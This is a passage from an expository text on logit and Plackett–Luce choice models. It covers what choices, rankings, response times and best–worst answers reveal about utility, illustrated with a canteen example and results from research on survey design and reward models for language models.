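Each kind of record is now enough by itself to measure the utility difference between curry and pasta. Comparisons of the pair give log(0.731/0.269) = 1, and choices from the full menu give log(0.665/0.245), which is also 1. Three of the rankings in the table put curry above pasta, and their probabilities add up to 0.731, so rankings give the same result.

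When Elif chose without error from a menu that never changed, her choices revealed only her favourite dish. With logit error, they reveal all the utility differences, because she occasionally chooses each of the other dishes, and the frequencies show how much lower each one's utility is. Rankings identify nothing more, though they may need fewer people or fewer days to estimate these differences precisely.

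Two things remain arbitrary. The first is the location of the scale, because adding 5 to every utility changes no difference and so no probability. Analysts therefore fix the utility of one option. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the utility that best fits people's comparisons is unique only once the analyst knows its value for one reference option.

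The second is the unit. If Elif's utilities were 20, 10 and 0 and her errors were ten times as large, she would make the same choices. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* multiplies every utility by a scale parameter µ and shows that data identify only the products. Analysts usually set µ to 1, which in effect measures utility in units of error. The ratio between two gaps does not depend on the unit, so for Elif the step from soup to pasta is still as large as the step from pasta to curry.

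If Ines and Tomás had errors of the size the logit model assumes when µ is 1, Ines would choose curry over pasta 73% of the time and pasta over soup 99.9% of the time, and the two percentages would be swapped for Tomás. But the errors have to be large enough to show up in the choices we observe. If Elif's errors were a tenth as large, she would choose pasta over curry about once in 22,000 lunches. With no error at all, choices would show only the order of each person's preferences.

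### How much depends on the error distribution

Suppose an analyst assumes normal errors and sees that Elif's two adjacent comparisons both have a choice probability of 0.731. The normal distribution's cumulative probability reaches 0.731 at 0.616 standard deviations above the mean, so the two utility gaps add up to 1.232, which corresponds to a probability of 0.891 that Elif chooses curry over soup. The logit model predicts 0.881, and exponential errors, which Yellott also considers, give 0.855.

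An analyst who knew the adjacent probabilities exactly would still need about 4,000 comparisons of curry and soup for the difference between 0.881 and 0.891 to reach two standard errors. In 1969, Dawkins collected many comparisons to test a model that makes the same predictions for pairs as exponential errors do. According to Yellott, all three models fit Dawkins's data very well.

The models differ more over the size of the utility gaps. Suppose a diner prefers one dish to another 73.1% of the time. The table shows how many times larger the utility gap must be in a second pair, where she chooses more consistently.

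| Assumed error | Second pair at 88.1% | Second pair at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 times | 5 times |
| Gumbel | 2 times | 7 times |
| Exponential | 2.3 times | 10 times |

The choice of model has little effect on the estimated utility gap between two options when a person often wavers between them. If she almost always answers the same way, the data show that the gap is large, but the estimate of its size depends on the model.

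All three models also assume that the error is added to the utility and has the same distribution for every dish. Suppose instead that Elif's utilities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and that the error multiplies them. Taking logarithms turns this into the original model, so her choice probabilities are the same, but now the gap between curry and pasta is 2.7 times the gap between pasta and soup. Yellott notes that any increasing transformation of the totals leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Choice frequencies therefore determine relative gaps only on the scale where error is equally large everywhere. Whether that scale also measures how much Elif enjoys her lunch is a separate question, as it was for utilities from lotteries.

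### Can data reveal the error distribution?

The analyst could try to learn the error distribution from the choices instead of assuming it. Pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify it, because they depend only on the distribution of the difference between two errors. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, and Yellott shows that some other error distributions also produce logistic differences.

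The simplest example is the Gumbel distribution's mirror image, with the longer tail on the left. It gives Elif the same probabilities for all three pairs, but not for the full menu:

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel error | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Mirror-image error | 0.702 | 0.245 | 0.053 |

Under Gumbel errors, a dish with low utility sometimes gets a large positive error and is chosen over both of the others. Under the mirror-image distribution, large negative errors are more common. A large negative error for another dish helps soup less when soup is compared with two dishes rather than one.

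Yellott proved that if the data cover every pair and every menu of three, Gumbel errors, which the logit model assumes, are the only ones whose predictions agree with Luce's axiom for every set of utilities the options might have. This is a result about models, so one person's choices among three dishes would not be enough to establish the distribution. The theorem also requires the errors to be independent and to have the same distribution for every option. Without independence, he saw no hope of identifying the distribution from choices.

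Choices between two options are enough to distinguish normal errors from every other distribution that meets the same requirements. For errors in general, Yellott conjectured that menus of three would always be enough. A year later, in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, Yellott (1978) refuted this by constructing infinitely many pairs of error distributions that no experiment with three options can tell apart. The theorem about the logit model still holds.

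Asking for rankings does not help. Yellott proved that if two models of this kind make the same predictions for all choices among n options, they also make the same predictions for rankings of them. This holds even though there are more possible rankings than choices (three options have six possible rankings but only three possible choices).

### Strong preferences and steady answers

Because error sets the unit of utility, comparing strength of preference between people is risky. Farid has the same ranking as Elif, but he chooses curry over pasta 88.1% of the time, and a logit model fitted to his choices gives utilities of 4, 2 and 0. He may feel twice as strongly as Elif about his lunch, or he may feel the same as she does and have errors half the size, perhaps because he pays more attention to the menu. Both explanations predict the same choices from every menu. An analyst who adds up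 a group's fitted utilities therefore gives more weight to people with smaller errors, whether or not their preferences are stronger.

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that few marketing researchers recognised that the unit of logit utility is inversely related to the error variance. Later researchers tried to estimate differences in people's tastes separately from differences in how random their choices are. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model that allows for both, and compares it with simpler ones on ten data sets.

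Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that attempts to separate the two are misguided. Suppose each person's utility from a dish depends on its taste, price and healthiness, with a weight for each. If one person chooses more consistently than another, all her weights appear larger by the same factor. But her weights could also all be larger because she cares more about every aspect of a meal. A model that allows the weights to be correlated across people already covers both cases. If adding a separate term for scale improves the fit, Hess and Rose attribute the improvement to a more flexible distribution of the weights.

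Ratios between one person's weights avoid this problem. If an extra pound on the price lowers Elif's utility by 0.5 and Farid's by 1, both would pay £2 more for curry than for pasta, because the unit of utility cancels in the ratio. Their preferences can therefore be compared in money, although a pound may matter less to one of them than to the other. Hess and Rose also accept that an analyst might separate scale from taste by using a second kind of measurement that depends on the same scale.

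### Options that no comparison links

Suppose Elif compares curry with pasta and soup with salad, but never compares dishes across the two pairs. Adding 100 to the utilities of both soup and salad changes none of the probabilities the analyst observes, so even with unlimited answers, the analyst cannot tell whether she prefers salad to curry. If she also compares pasta with soup, the comparisons link all four dishes, and the analyst can use the logit model to identify the utility difference between any two of them.

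When data are limited, a weak link between options can be almost as bad as none. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a measure of how well a set of comparisons connects the options on which the analyst will later use the utility. The measure is low if two candidate utilities could nearly agree on the comparisons in the data and still differ widely on those options.

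They tested the measure on reward models, which assign utilities to a language model's responses. Each reward model was trained on 10,000 comparisons from one of four public datasets and then predicted comparisons from UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction-following. Two of the four datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, focus on safety. "Margin" in the table is the typical size of the learned utility gaps.

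| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but led to better predictions than the two safety datasets, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback led to the best predictions despite having lower connectivity than SHP, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its larger margin. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of connectivity, because the four datasets differ in many other ways and UltraFeedback comes from the same source as the test data.

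### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is false

An analyst can fit the Bradley–Terry model to any set of comparisons, including ones that contradict it. If the model is true, odds multiply across comparisons. For example, the odds of choosing curry over soup equal the odds of choosing curry over pasta times the odds of choosing pasta over soup. Many patterns of preference violate this rule, including all cycles.

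Pukdee and colleagues describe a way of collecting data that guarantees the model's form. For each question, the preferred response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. The score depends on how the two sources write, so it need not be anyone's utility. If the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may be false.

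Fitting the model produces scores even when the model is false. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these are the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true ones. They define closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the analyst asked about and how often.

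Suppose a diner chooses curry over pasta 73.1% of the time, pasta over soup 73.1% of the time, and curry over soup half the time. The fitted utility gaps between curry and pasta and between pasta and soup are equal, but their size depends on how often the diner is offered curry and soup.

| Frequency of the curry–soup pair | Each fitted gap | Predicted curry over soup |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of each other pair's | 0.83 | 84% |
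| The same as each other pair's | 0.32 | 65% |
| Ten times each other pair's | 0.04 | 52% |

The diner has the same preferences in every row. More answers would make each estimate more precise without bringing the three closer together.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They started with preferences that obey the Bradley–Terry model, then altered them to violate it without changing the best-fitting scores. In both cases, the scores estimated from 131,072 comparisons came close to the best-fitting ones. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences obeyed the model and 6.6 points when they violated it. More data had reduced the second error from 10.2 points but can't reduce it to zero.

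### Response times and stated strength

Elif's choice probabilities were easy to estimate because she eats at the canteen every day. Companies that train language models on human feedback commonly fit the Bradley–Terry model too, but a person typically judges each pair of responses only once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that this makes strength of preference hard to infer from the choices alone. The fitted utility differences depend heavily on how the model generalises from one pair to another.

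People often decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times could help measure its strength. But some people are faster than others in general, and longer texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same annotator (a person paid to make them).

The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and applies the Plackett–Luce model to the ranking, treating each comparison as an item. An item's utility in this model is the comparison's strength s, which is the utility of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. An artificial item with a strength of 0 goes at the bottom of every ranking, so fitting the model favors giving each preferred response the higher utility. For k comparisons in order of speed, the probability of the ranking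 is the product, over j from 1 to k, of e^(s_j)/(e^(s_j) + … + e^(s_k) + 1). With a single comparison this is e^s/(e^s + 1), the Bradley–Terry formula, so analysts can mix comparisons with and without response times.

The order of preference strengths is informative even without random error. For Tomás, the gap between curry and pasta is the largest of the three between neighbouring dishes, and for Ines it is the smallest. If response times reflect these gaps, choosing between curry and pasta takes Tomás the least time of the three choices and Ines the most. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, an ordering of utility differences identifies a utility up to its zero point and unit. With only four dishes, the ordering would only narrow the possibilities.

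In simulations, where the true utilities were known, *ResponseRank* matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61–83% of the data and better recovered the relative sizes of the utility differences. The simulated annotators differed in speed, and in the versions with random error about 8% of their choices were wrong. Much of *ResponseRank*'s advantage came from the response times, since shuffling them removed that much of it.

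Real annotators' response times did not improve reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four verdicts on each comparison. They trained reward models with different signals of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

Response times did poorly there, possibly because the annotators also had to rate and justify their verdicts, which took time unrelated to strength of preference. Annotators had also stated whether each preference was slight or clear. Using those statements raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement between the four annotators was the most useful signal. Using it raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and the method then matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer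 comparisons.

These gains are in predicting which response is better. The experiment could not directly check whether the learned utility gaps were right, because nobody knows the true utilities of the responses in MultiPref. Some of the benefit may also come from something other than information about preference strength. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, *ResponseRank* beat the main Bradley–Terry model even with random strength rankings, apparently because the ranking task reduced overfitting. That benefit did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

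Agreement among annotators is also different from how strongly each one prefers a response. Four annotators can agree completely when each only slightly prefers the same response, and split evenly when all four have strong preferences.

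## How much more a ranking tells than a choice

Under the logit model, choices and rankings identify the same utility differences, so rankings are useful mainly because they require fewer people or fewer questions. How many fewer depends on which utility difference the analyst wants to measure and on whether people order their less preferred options as carefully as they pick a favourite.

### Successive choices

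A ranking of k options contains k−1 successive choices, because only one option remains for last place. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, call the Plackett–Luce model the "exploded logit model" because it breaks each ranking into these choices and applies the logit formula to each one. They stress that the model can hold even if people don't rank the options by choosing from the top down.

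Their version of the model also handles ties. If Elif puts curry first and gives pasta and soup the same rank, they assume that she prefers one of the two but the analyst doesn't know which. The probability of her answer is then the sum of the probabilities of the two possible rankings, 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665. This is also the probability that she chooses curry from the full menu, so a choice is equivalent to a ranking in which everything below the top is tied.

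Elif usually picks curry first, so her second choice is usually between pasta and soup. That choice adds information about the pair that her first choices mostly lack, because she picks soup first only 9% of the time. The standard large-sample formula for the precision of logit estimates gives the number of choices from the full menu needed to measure each utility gap as precisely as 100 rankings.

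| Utility gap | Choices equivalent to 100 rankings |
|---|---|
| Curry and pasta | 132 |
| Curry and soup | 212 |
| Pasta and soup | 320 |

Elif makes two selections for each ranking. If the analyst cares only about her two favourites, the ranking is worth about a third more than the first selection alone. If the analyst wants to know how she compares pasta with soup, the ranking is worth more than three times as much as the first selection alone.

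Longer rankings reduce the number of respondents needed even further. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated people who ranked five options that differed on three attributes. When the simulated people chose according to the logit model, full rankings from 100 people gave about as precise an estimate of each attribute's weight as first choices from 300. This gain is slightly less than the fourfold gain suggested by counting the four successive choices in a ranking of five.

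### Larger menus and longer answers

To learn more from each question, an analyst could also enlarge the menu and still ask only for a favourite. Saha and Gopalan (2018) prove in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* that this gains almost nothing in the hardest cases.

In their problem there are n options, and the analyst shows k of them at a time, choosing each menu after seeing the earlier answers. The answers follow the logit model. The analyst must find an option that is nearly the best, meaning that people would prefer it to the true best with probability above ½ − ε, and may fail with probability at most δ. If people name only their favourite, the number of menus needed is proportional to (n/ε²) ln(1/δ). This number does not depend on k, so the analyst needs as many menus of twenty as pairs, up to a constant factor.

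Each menu has one winner, whatever its size. Suppose ten options are equally good. Showing all ten at once instead of two at a time puts each option on five times as many menus, but each option wins a tenth of the time instead of half, so it wins the same number of times.

If people instead name their top m options in order, the number of menus needed falls to (n/(mε²)) ln(1/δ). Asking for the top five instead of the favourite therefore cuts the number of menus by a factor of about five. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, find the same reduction by a factor of m when the goal is to put all n options in nearly the right order. That goal takes more menus, because ln(n/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

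One of their methods for recovering the order includes the same option on every menu and estimates how often each of the others is chosen over it. If curry is always available, for example, the analyst can compare pasta with soup even if the two never appear on the same menu. This relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing pasta over curry to be the same whatever else is on the menu.

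These results describe how the number of menus grows but don't give the number for a particular survey. The number of menus also doesn't measure effort, because someone who names her top five still makes five selections, so the total number of selections stays about the same. Ranking saves the most work when most of the effort is in reading the menu, as with long descriptions of policies or medical treatments.

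### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of k options also implies k(k−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Analysts often extract them all, which Saha and Gopalan call rank breaking, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. If the logit model is true, the estimates approach the right utilities as the data grow, because one option ranks above another as often as it would win a direct comparison. Elif, for example, puts curry above pasta in 73.1% of her rankings, just as she does when she compares only those two.

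The pairs in a ranking are not independent pieces of evidence. Three independent comparisons of curry, pasta and soup could come out in eight ways, but a ranking can produce only six of them, since the other two are cycles. Once Elif has put curry above pasta and pasta above soup, her preference for curry over soup follows. An analyst who counts it as a third piece of evidence overstates how much she has revealed. The overstatement grows with the length of the ranking. For example, a ranking of six options contains 15 pairs but takes only five successive choices.

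Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, measured the overstatement in political surveys. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several attributes of each option and estimate how much each attribute changes the chance that people select an option. Robinson and colleagues computed the standard errors of these estimates once by treating all the pairs as independent and once by clustering, which allows for any dependence among the same person's answers.

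| Options per menu | Clustered standard error ÷ unclustered |
|---|---|
| 2 (choice) | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.78 |

With six options, ignoring the dependence makes the estimates look about as precise as they would be with three times as many respondents.

Even with the correct standard errors, rankings were more precise than choices. In one experiment, some respondents chose from six pairs while others ranked four sets of three, so everyone evaluated twelve options. The experiment covered both candidates for the US House of Representatives and federal budgets. Ranking reduced the standard errors by 12–13%. Four rankings of three contain eight successive choices, and eight independent choices would reduce standard errors by 13% compared with six. The four rankings also imply twelve pairwise comparisons, but twelve independent pairs would have reduced standard errors by 29%.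 The gain therefore matches the number of successive choices much better than the number of pairs.

In a second experiment, respondents ranked up to six options, and the standard errors fell by as much as 55%. Robinson and colleagues still recommend four options for most surveys, because longer rankings make their two assumptions less likely to hold. They assume that people's answers are transitive and that the other options on the menu don't affect how people order a given pair. In their tests, fewer than 25% of answers violated the second assumption even with six options, and excluding the respondents who gave those answers barely changed the estimates.

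Researchers who train AI systems on preferences can also fit the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings or split the rankings into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarises theoretical work that mostly favours whole rankings. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed that fitting whole rankings uses the data more efficiently. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that it is less fragile when preferences are nearly certain, when small errors in some comparisons can greatly change the predictions for others. Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can reduce the feedback needed if the analyst picks informative options, but in their experiments splitting the rankings was faster and worked better.

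Katkuri and colleagues then compared the two methods on three tasks for a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, ranked pictures of the arm by how close it was to finishing the task. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the arm learned from the reward model. The table gives the average success rate over five training runs, with four questions in each round.

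| Task | Rankings of five, fitted whole | Rankings of five, split into pairs | Single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 81% | 89% | 89% |
| Close a door | 54% | 47% | 39% |
| Press a button | 26% | 7% | 38% |

The largest difference between whole and split rankings was on the button task (p = 0.045), but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.405). Five runs are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. More surprisingly, rankings did not clearly beat single comparisons, which contain a quarter as many successive choices. This may be because the AI model made more mistakes when ordering five similar pictures, but the experiment did not measure this.

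### Best first or worst first

The probabilities of Elif's rankings also depend on whether she starts with her favourite dish or her least favourite. In the worst-first model, the probability that she picks a dish as the worst is proportional to e^(−u), which is 0.135 for curry, 0.368 for pasta and 1 for soup.

If she starts with the worst dish, she ranks curry first, soup second and pasta last by picking pasta as the worst of the three (probability 0.368/1.503 = 0.245) and then soup as worse than curry (1/1.135 = 0.881). The probability of this ranking is the product, 0.216, compared with 0.179 if she starts with the best.

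| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta, soup | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Pasta, curry, soup | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| Curry, soup, pasta | 0.179 | 0.216 |
| Soup, curry, pasta | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Pasta, soup, curry | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| Soup, pasta, curry | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Both columns imply the same probability for every pair. For example, curry ranks above pasta with a probability of 0.731 in each. An analyst who splits the rankings into pairs and counts only how often each dish ranks above each other dish would therefore miss the difference between the two models. However, the models differ in how often each dish comes first. Curry comes first 66.5% of the time in the best-first model and 70.2% in the worst-first model.

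Allison and Christakis note that coding the answers backwards in a logit model for two options only changes the signs of the estimates. With rankings of three or more options, it means fitting a different model. They attribute this to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Models with a symmetric error distribution, such as the normal, give the same results in either direction.

### Are the lower ranks reliable?

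If the logit model holds and people take equal care over every rank, an analyst should get about the same utilities from first places alone, from the top two places and from full rankings, with only the precision changing. But analysts have often found that the utilities change too.

Yan and Yoo trace the problem to Chapman and Staelin, who reported in 1982 that their estimates changed as they used more of each ranking. Chapman and Staelin proposed testing whether the successive choices agree with one another and keeping only the top ranks that pass. Hausman and Ruud (1987), who studied rankings of eight mobile-phone options, found that the estimates shrank towards zero as they added lower ranks. They modelled this by giving each successive choice its own scale. The first choice has a scale of 1, and a scale of 0.5 for the third would mean that its errors are twice as large relative to the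 utilities. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) allowed for a more basic change, in which people judge lower-ranked options by different criteria.

The usual explanation was that ranking is hard work, and that people know what they like best but grow less certain, or less careful, as they move down the list. On this view, an analyst who uses full rankings gains precision but mixes good answers with bad ones.

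Yan and Yoo showed that the same pattern can arise when people rank perfectly. In their example, the utilities of three options are 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and each person has one set of errors and sorts the options by their totals without a slip. The errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance as the logit model's Gumbel errors. Suppose the options are curry, pasta and soup. With unlimited data, an analyst who fits the logit model gets these results:

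| Utility gap | Truth | From first places | From full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and soup | 2.22 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Pasta and soup | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.95 |

The estimates shrink even though nobody has become less careful. Part of the reason is that, with normal errors, a person's first choice is evidence about how they will rank the remaining options. Overall, 73% of people in the example rank pasta above soup. But if someone has put curry first, pasta probably did not get a large positive error, because pasta was curry's closest rival and such an error might have put it first. Among these people, only 70% rank pasta above soup. The logit model makes no allowance for this. The utilities it infers from first places predict 79%, so the second choices look noisier to the analyst than they should.

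The standard tests make the same mistake. Yan and Yoo simulated 10,000 samples of 500 people with these utilities and normal errors. The test for inconsistent ranking gave a false alarm in 78% of the samples, when it should do so in 5%. Hausman and Ruud's method gave an average scale of 0.67 for the second choice. In the simulations with five options, the estimated scales of the second, third and fourth choices were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63, which looks like steadily growing fatigue.

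When the error model is wrong, using more of each ranking can also make predictions worse. In the three-option example, the logit model correctly predicts that 68.6% of people choose curry when it is fitted to first places, but predicts 66.7% when it is fitted to full rankings. The effect is smaller when utilities are large relative to the errors, because the shape of the error distribution matters less.

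Yan and Yoo show that the usual evidence against people's ability to rank reliably is ambiguous, but not that people do rank reliably. A better test would use a model that does not itself produce signs of unreliability. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, propose the rank-ordered probit model, which assumes normal errors and accounts for what each choice reveals about the later ones. Analysts had rarely used it because its probabilities were hard to compute.

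Nair and colleagues first compared the models on simulated rankings of eight options. When the errors were normal, uniform or logistic, adding lower ranks shrank the probit estimates much less than the logit estimates. When the errors were Gumbel, adding lower ranks left the logit estimates stable but made the probit estimates grow. The probit model can therefore also be wrong, but it was the safer choice for three of the four distributions.

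Nair and colleagues then fitted both the logit and probit models to two sets of real rankings. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Under the logit model, estimated error was significantly higher in three of the four later choices, at the 10% level, but under the probit model it did not change significantly. They conclude that the apparent unreliability came from using the wrong error model. I think this conclusion is too strong for a sample of 91 people, especially as the probit estimates also pointed to more error at lower ranks.

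The results are more mixed in the other, larger data set, which contains 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses by minibus operators in Hong Kong. Under the probit model, the later choices still had significantly more error, but the increase was much smaller than under the logit model. Some of the unreliability may therefore be real, and the logit model exaggerates it.

Repeating a question tests reliability without any model of the errors. *Comparing Results of Ranking Conjoint Analyses, Best Worst Scaling, and Discrete Choice* describes an experiment in Barcelona in which 165 consumers saw ten menus of five olive oils and could decline all five. The tenth menu repeated the fifth. A third of the participants chose an oil from each menu, a third ranked the oils, and a third alternately picked the best and the worst option. In every group, 76–78% picked the same favourite both times, but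 only 49% of those who ranked the oils repeated the entire ranking.

The paper suggests that the extra effort of ranking made the answers less stable, but a ranking of five matches only if four successive choices all match. If about 77% of people repeated their first choice and 49% repeated the whole ranking, then 64% of those who repeated their first choice also repeated the other three, equivalent to about 86% for each of those three choices. Later choices come from smaller menus, where chance agreement is more likely, so this doesn't prove that people took equal care throughout. But the drop from 77% to 49% is not evidence that the lower ranks were worse.

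### Do people choose what they rank first?

So far the analyst has assumed that a person would choose the option they rank first. Researchers can test this by asking one group to choose and another to rank, then keeping only the first place from each ranking, which they call a recoded ranking. If people use the same preferences in both tasks, the choices and the recoded rankings should agree.

Early comparisons found that rankings and choices gave different results. Boyle and colleagues reported such differences in 2001 and suggested that people think differently when they rank. But some of these comparisons also varied the survey design or the statistical method, so the task itself may not have caused the differences.

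In *Would You Choose Your Preferred Option?*, Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos (2008) tried to avoid those problems in a survey about replanting cork oaks in southern Spain. They found no statistically significant difference between the choice and ranking results. Each group had about 450 people, and each person answered eight questions. The supplement, *AJAE appendix for 'Would you choose your preferred option?'* (2007), compares how often people chose each of 17 options with how often they ranked it first. For 15 of the options, the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

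The two exceptions are odd because the gaps are small. People chose one of these options 63.8% of the time and ranked it first 61.2% of the time, and they chose the other 3.4% of the time and ranked it first 3.6% of the time. Elsewhere in the same comparison, a gap of six percentage points was not significant. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the results were the same. In one of the appendix's models, two summary measures of the programme's value were 34% and 74% higher when estimated from rankings than from choices, and the larger difference was significant (p = 0.011).

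Respondents to a survey about a forest don't have to pay for what they choose, so Akaichi, Nayga and Gil (2012), in *Are Results from Non-Hypothetical Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis … Similar?*, used real purchases. They had 86 students evaluate combinations of a sandwich and a drink. There were four sandwiches, including a hamburger and an omelette, and four drinks, at prices from €3.35 to €4.75. Each student saw 16 menus with three combinations and the option of buying nothing. The researchers randomly assigned each student to either a choosing task or a ranking task. Students knew that they would have to buy one of their selections, drawn at random.

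The two groups' answers implied similar utilities. Both sets of utilities predicted students' choices about equally well, including choices the researchers had kept out of the estimation, and generally gave similar estimates of what students would pay. The journal version of the study, published in 2013, also used larger menus. The results from choosing and ranking again agreed on menus of four options but diverged on menus of eight, possibly because ordering eight options takes so much effort that people give less attention to which comes first.

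The olive-oil experiment used menus of five oils and found a few differences between choosing and ranking. When the researchers used only the first place from each ranking, the weights people gave to attributes such as origin and brand differed significantly between the formats in six of 18 comparisons. Willingness to pay differed significantly in only one of 15. The paper doesn't explain this contrast, but a difference in scale could account for some of it, because scale affects the weights but cancels out of willingness to pay. The estimates were also imprecise, because each group had only 55 people. The premium for extra virgin oil was €0.98 among those who chose and €1.95 among those who ranked.

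The incentives could have caused a difference in error between choosing and ranking. Participants who chose an oil from a menu bought it if the researchers drew that menu. For those who ranked, the draw also decided which of the five oils they bought, with a 34% chance of their favourite, 26% of their second choice and smaller chances for the rest. Putting the top two in the wrong order therefore lowered the chance of getting the better one by only 8 percentage points. This gave them a reason to rank honestly, but less reason to think hard about their favourite than participants who chose had.

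Robinson and colleagues also assigned people at random to choose or rank, and found that the attributes had similar effects in both tasks, for candidates and for budgets. Their rankings covered three options, so the result fits the pattern that the two tasks agree when menus are small.

### Best–worst questions

A best–worst question asks for the best option on a menu and then the worst. Like ranking from the top down, it reveals more than a favourite. The two answers give the full ranking of three options, but with four they leave the middle two unordered, and a second round of the same questions would settle their order. Supporters of the method argue that people find extremes easier to identify than the middle of a list.

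The olive-oil experiment seems to support them. After the main task, all participants chose from a new menu of ten oils. Utilities estimated from the full best–worst answers predicted these choices better than utilities estimated from choices or ordinary rankings. But the best–worst answers were no more stable than rankings. When the menu came up again, 45% of people repeated all their best–worst answers, compared with 49% for rankings.

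The analysis also treated the best–worst answers as if people had always picked the best remaining option. Under the logit model, picking the worst is a different process, so neither the best-first nor the worst-first formula describes someone who alternates between picking the best and picking the worst. The resulting error may be small, as it is for rankings of three, but the experiment cannot separate it from real differences in how people answer.

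Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022), in *Two for the price of one*, randomly assigned people to best–worst questions, ranking, or "best–best" questions, which ask for the best option and then the best of those that remain. All three formats gave more precise estimates than first choices alone. However, people's first and second choices implied different preferences, and so did the three formats, even after the researchers allowed for differences in scale.

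First choices in the best–worst format were consistent and informative, but its second choices, in which people picked the worst option, performed less well than those in the other two formats. Best–best questions had the most statistically efficient second choices, and ranking did best on people's own reports of how difficult the task was and whether they liked it. Yan and Yoo's simulations show that the logit-based model could have created some of the difference between first and second choices. Huls and colleagues take the difference as a reason for caution about going beyond first choices, and recommend best–best questions or ranking to researchers who do.

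## Inferring a population's rankings from its choices

Most models so far treat differences between people's answers as random error around one set of utilities. But diners may also choose differently because their tastes differ. Suppose everyone at the canteen has a fixed ranking of the dishes, with no ties, and always takes the highest-ranked dish on the menu. The analyst knows what share of diners choose each dish from each menu, and wants to know what share hold each ranking.

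The analyst assumes nothing about errors or the size of utility gaps, but does assume that the same population faces every menu. Wang (2026) proves in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that without this assumption, perfectly rational people could produce any choice frequencies.

As with a single person, a population's full rankings determine its choices from every menu, and those choices include all the pairwise comparisons. For a population, however, the pairwise comparisons don't determine the choices from every menu, and those choices don't determine the full rankings.

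### Pairs do not determine choices from larger menus

Half of one population ranks three dishes curry–pasta–soup, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them soup–pasta–curry. In a second population, a sixth of the diners hold each of the six possible rankings. Both populations split evenly when choosing between any two of the dishes. But when all three are available, nobody in the first population takes pasta, while a third of the second population does.

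If diners split evenly on every pair, the share who choose pasta from the full menu can be anywhere from zero to 50%. It reaches 50% when half the diners rank the dishes pasta–curry–soup and the other half rank them soup–curry–pasta. It cannot be higher, because everyone who chooses pasta from the full menu also prefers it to curry, and only half the diners do.

In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) studies this problem for secret ballots on pairs of options. If diners vote on each pair from a menu of curry, pasta and soup, some share of them will prefer curry to pasta, some share pasta to soup, and some share soup to curry. Every ranking of the three dishes agrees with either one or two of these preferences, so the three shares must add up to between 1 and 2. If the total is strictly between 1 and 2 and diners disagree about every pair, populations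 with different mixes of rankings would produce the same votes on pairs but make different choices from the full menu.

Sometimes only one mix of rankings fits a population's choices. For example, if two-thirds of diners prefer curry to pasta, two-thirds prefer pasta to soup, and two-thirds prefer soup to curry, then diners hold two of these three preferences on average. Nobody who ranks the dishes can hold all three, so every diner must hold exactly two. A third must therefore rank the dishes curry–pasta–soup, a third pasta–soup–curry, and a third soup–curry–pasta. We can infer this even though the majority preferences form a cycle.

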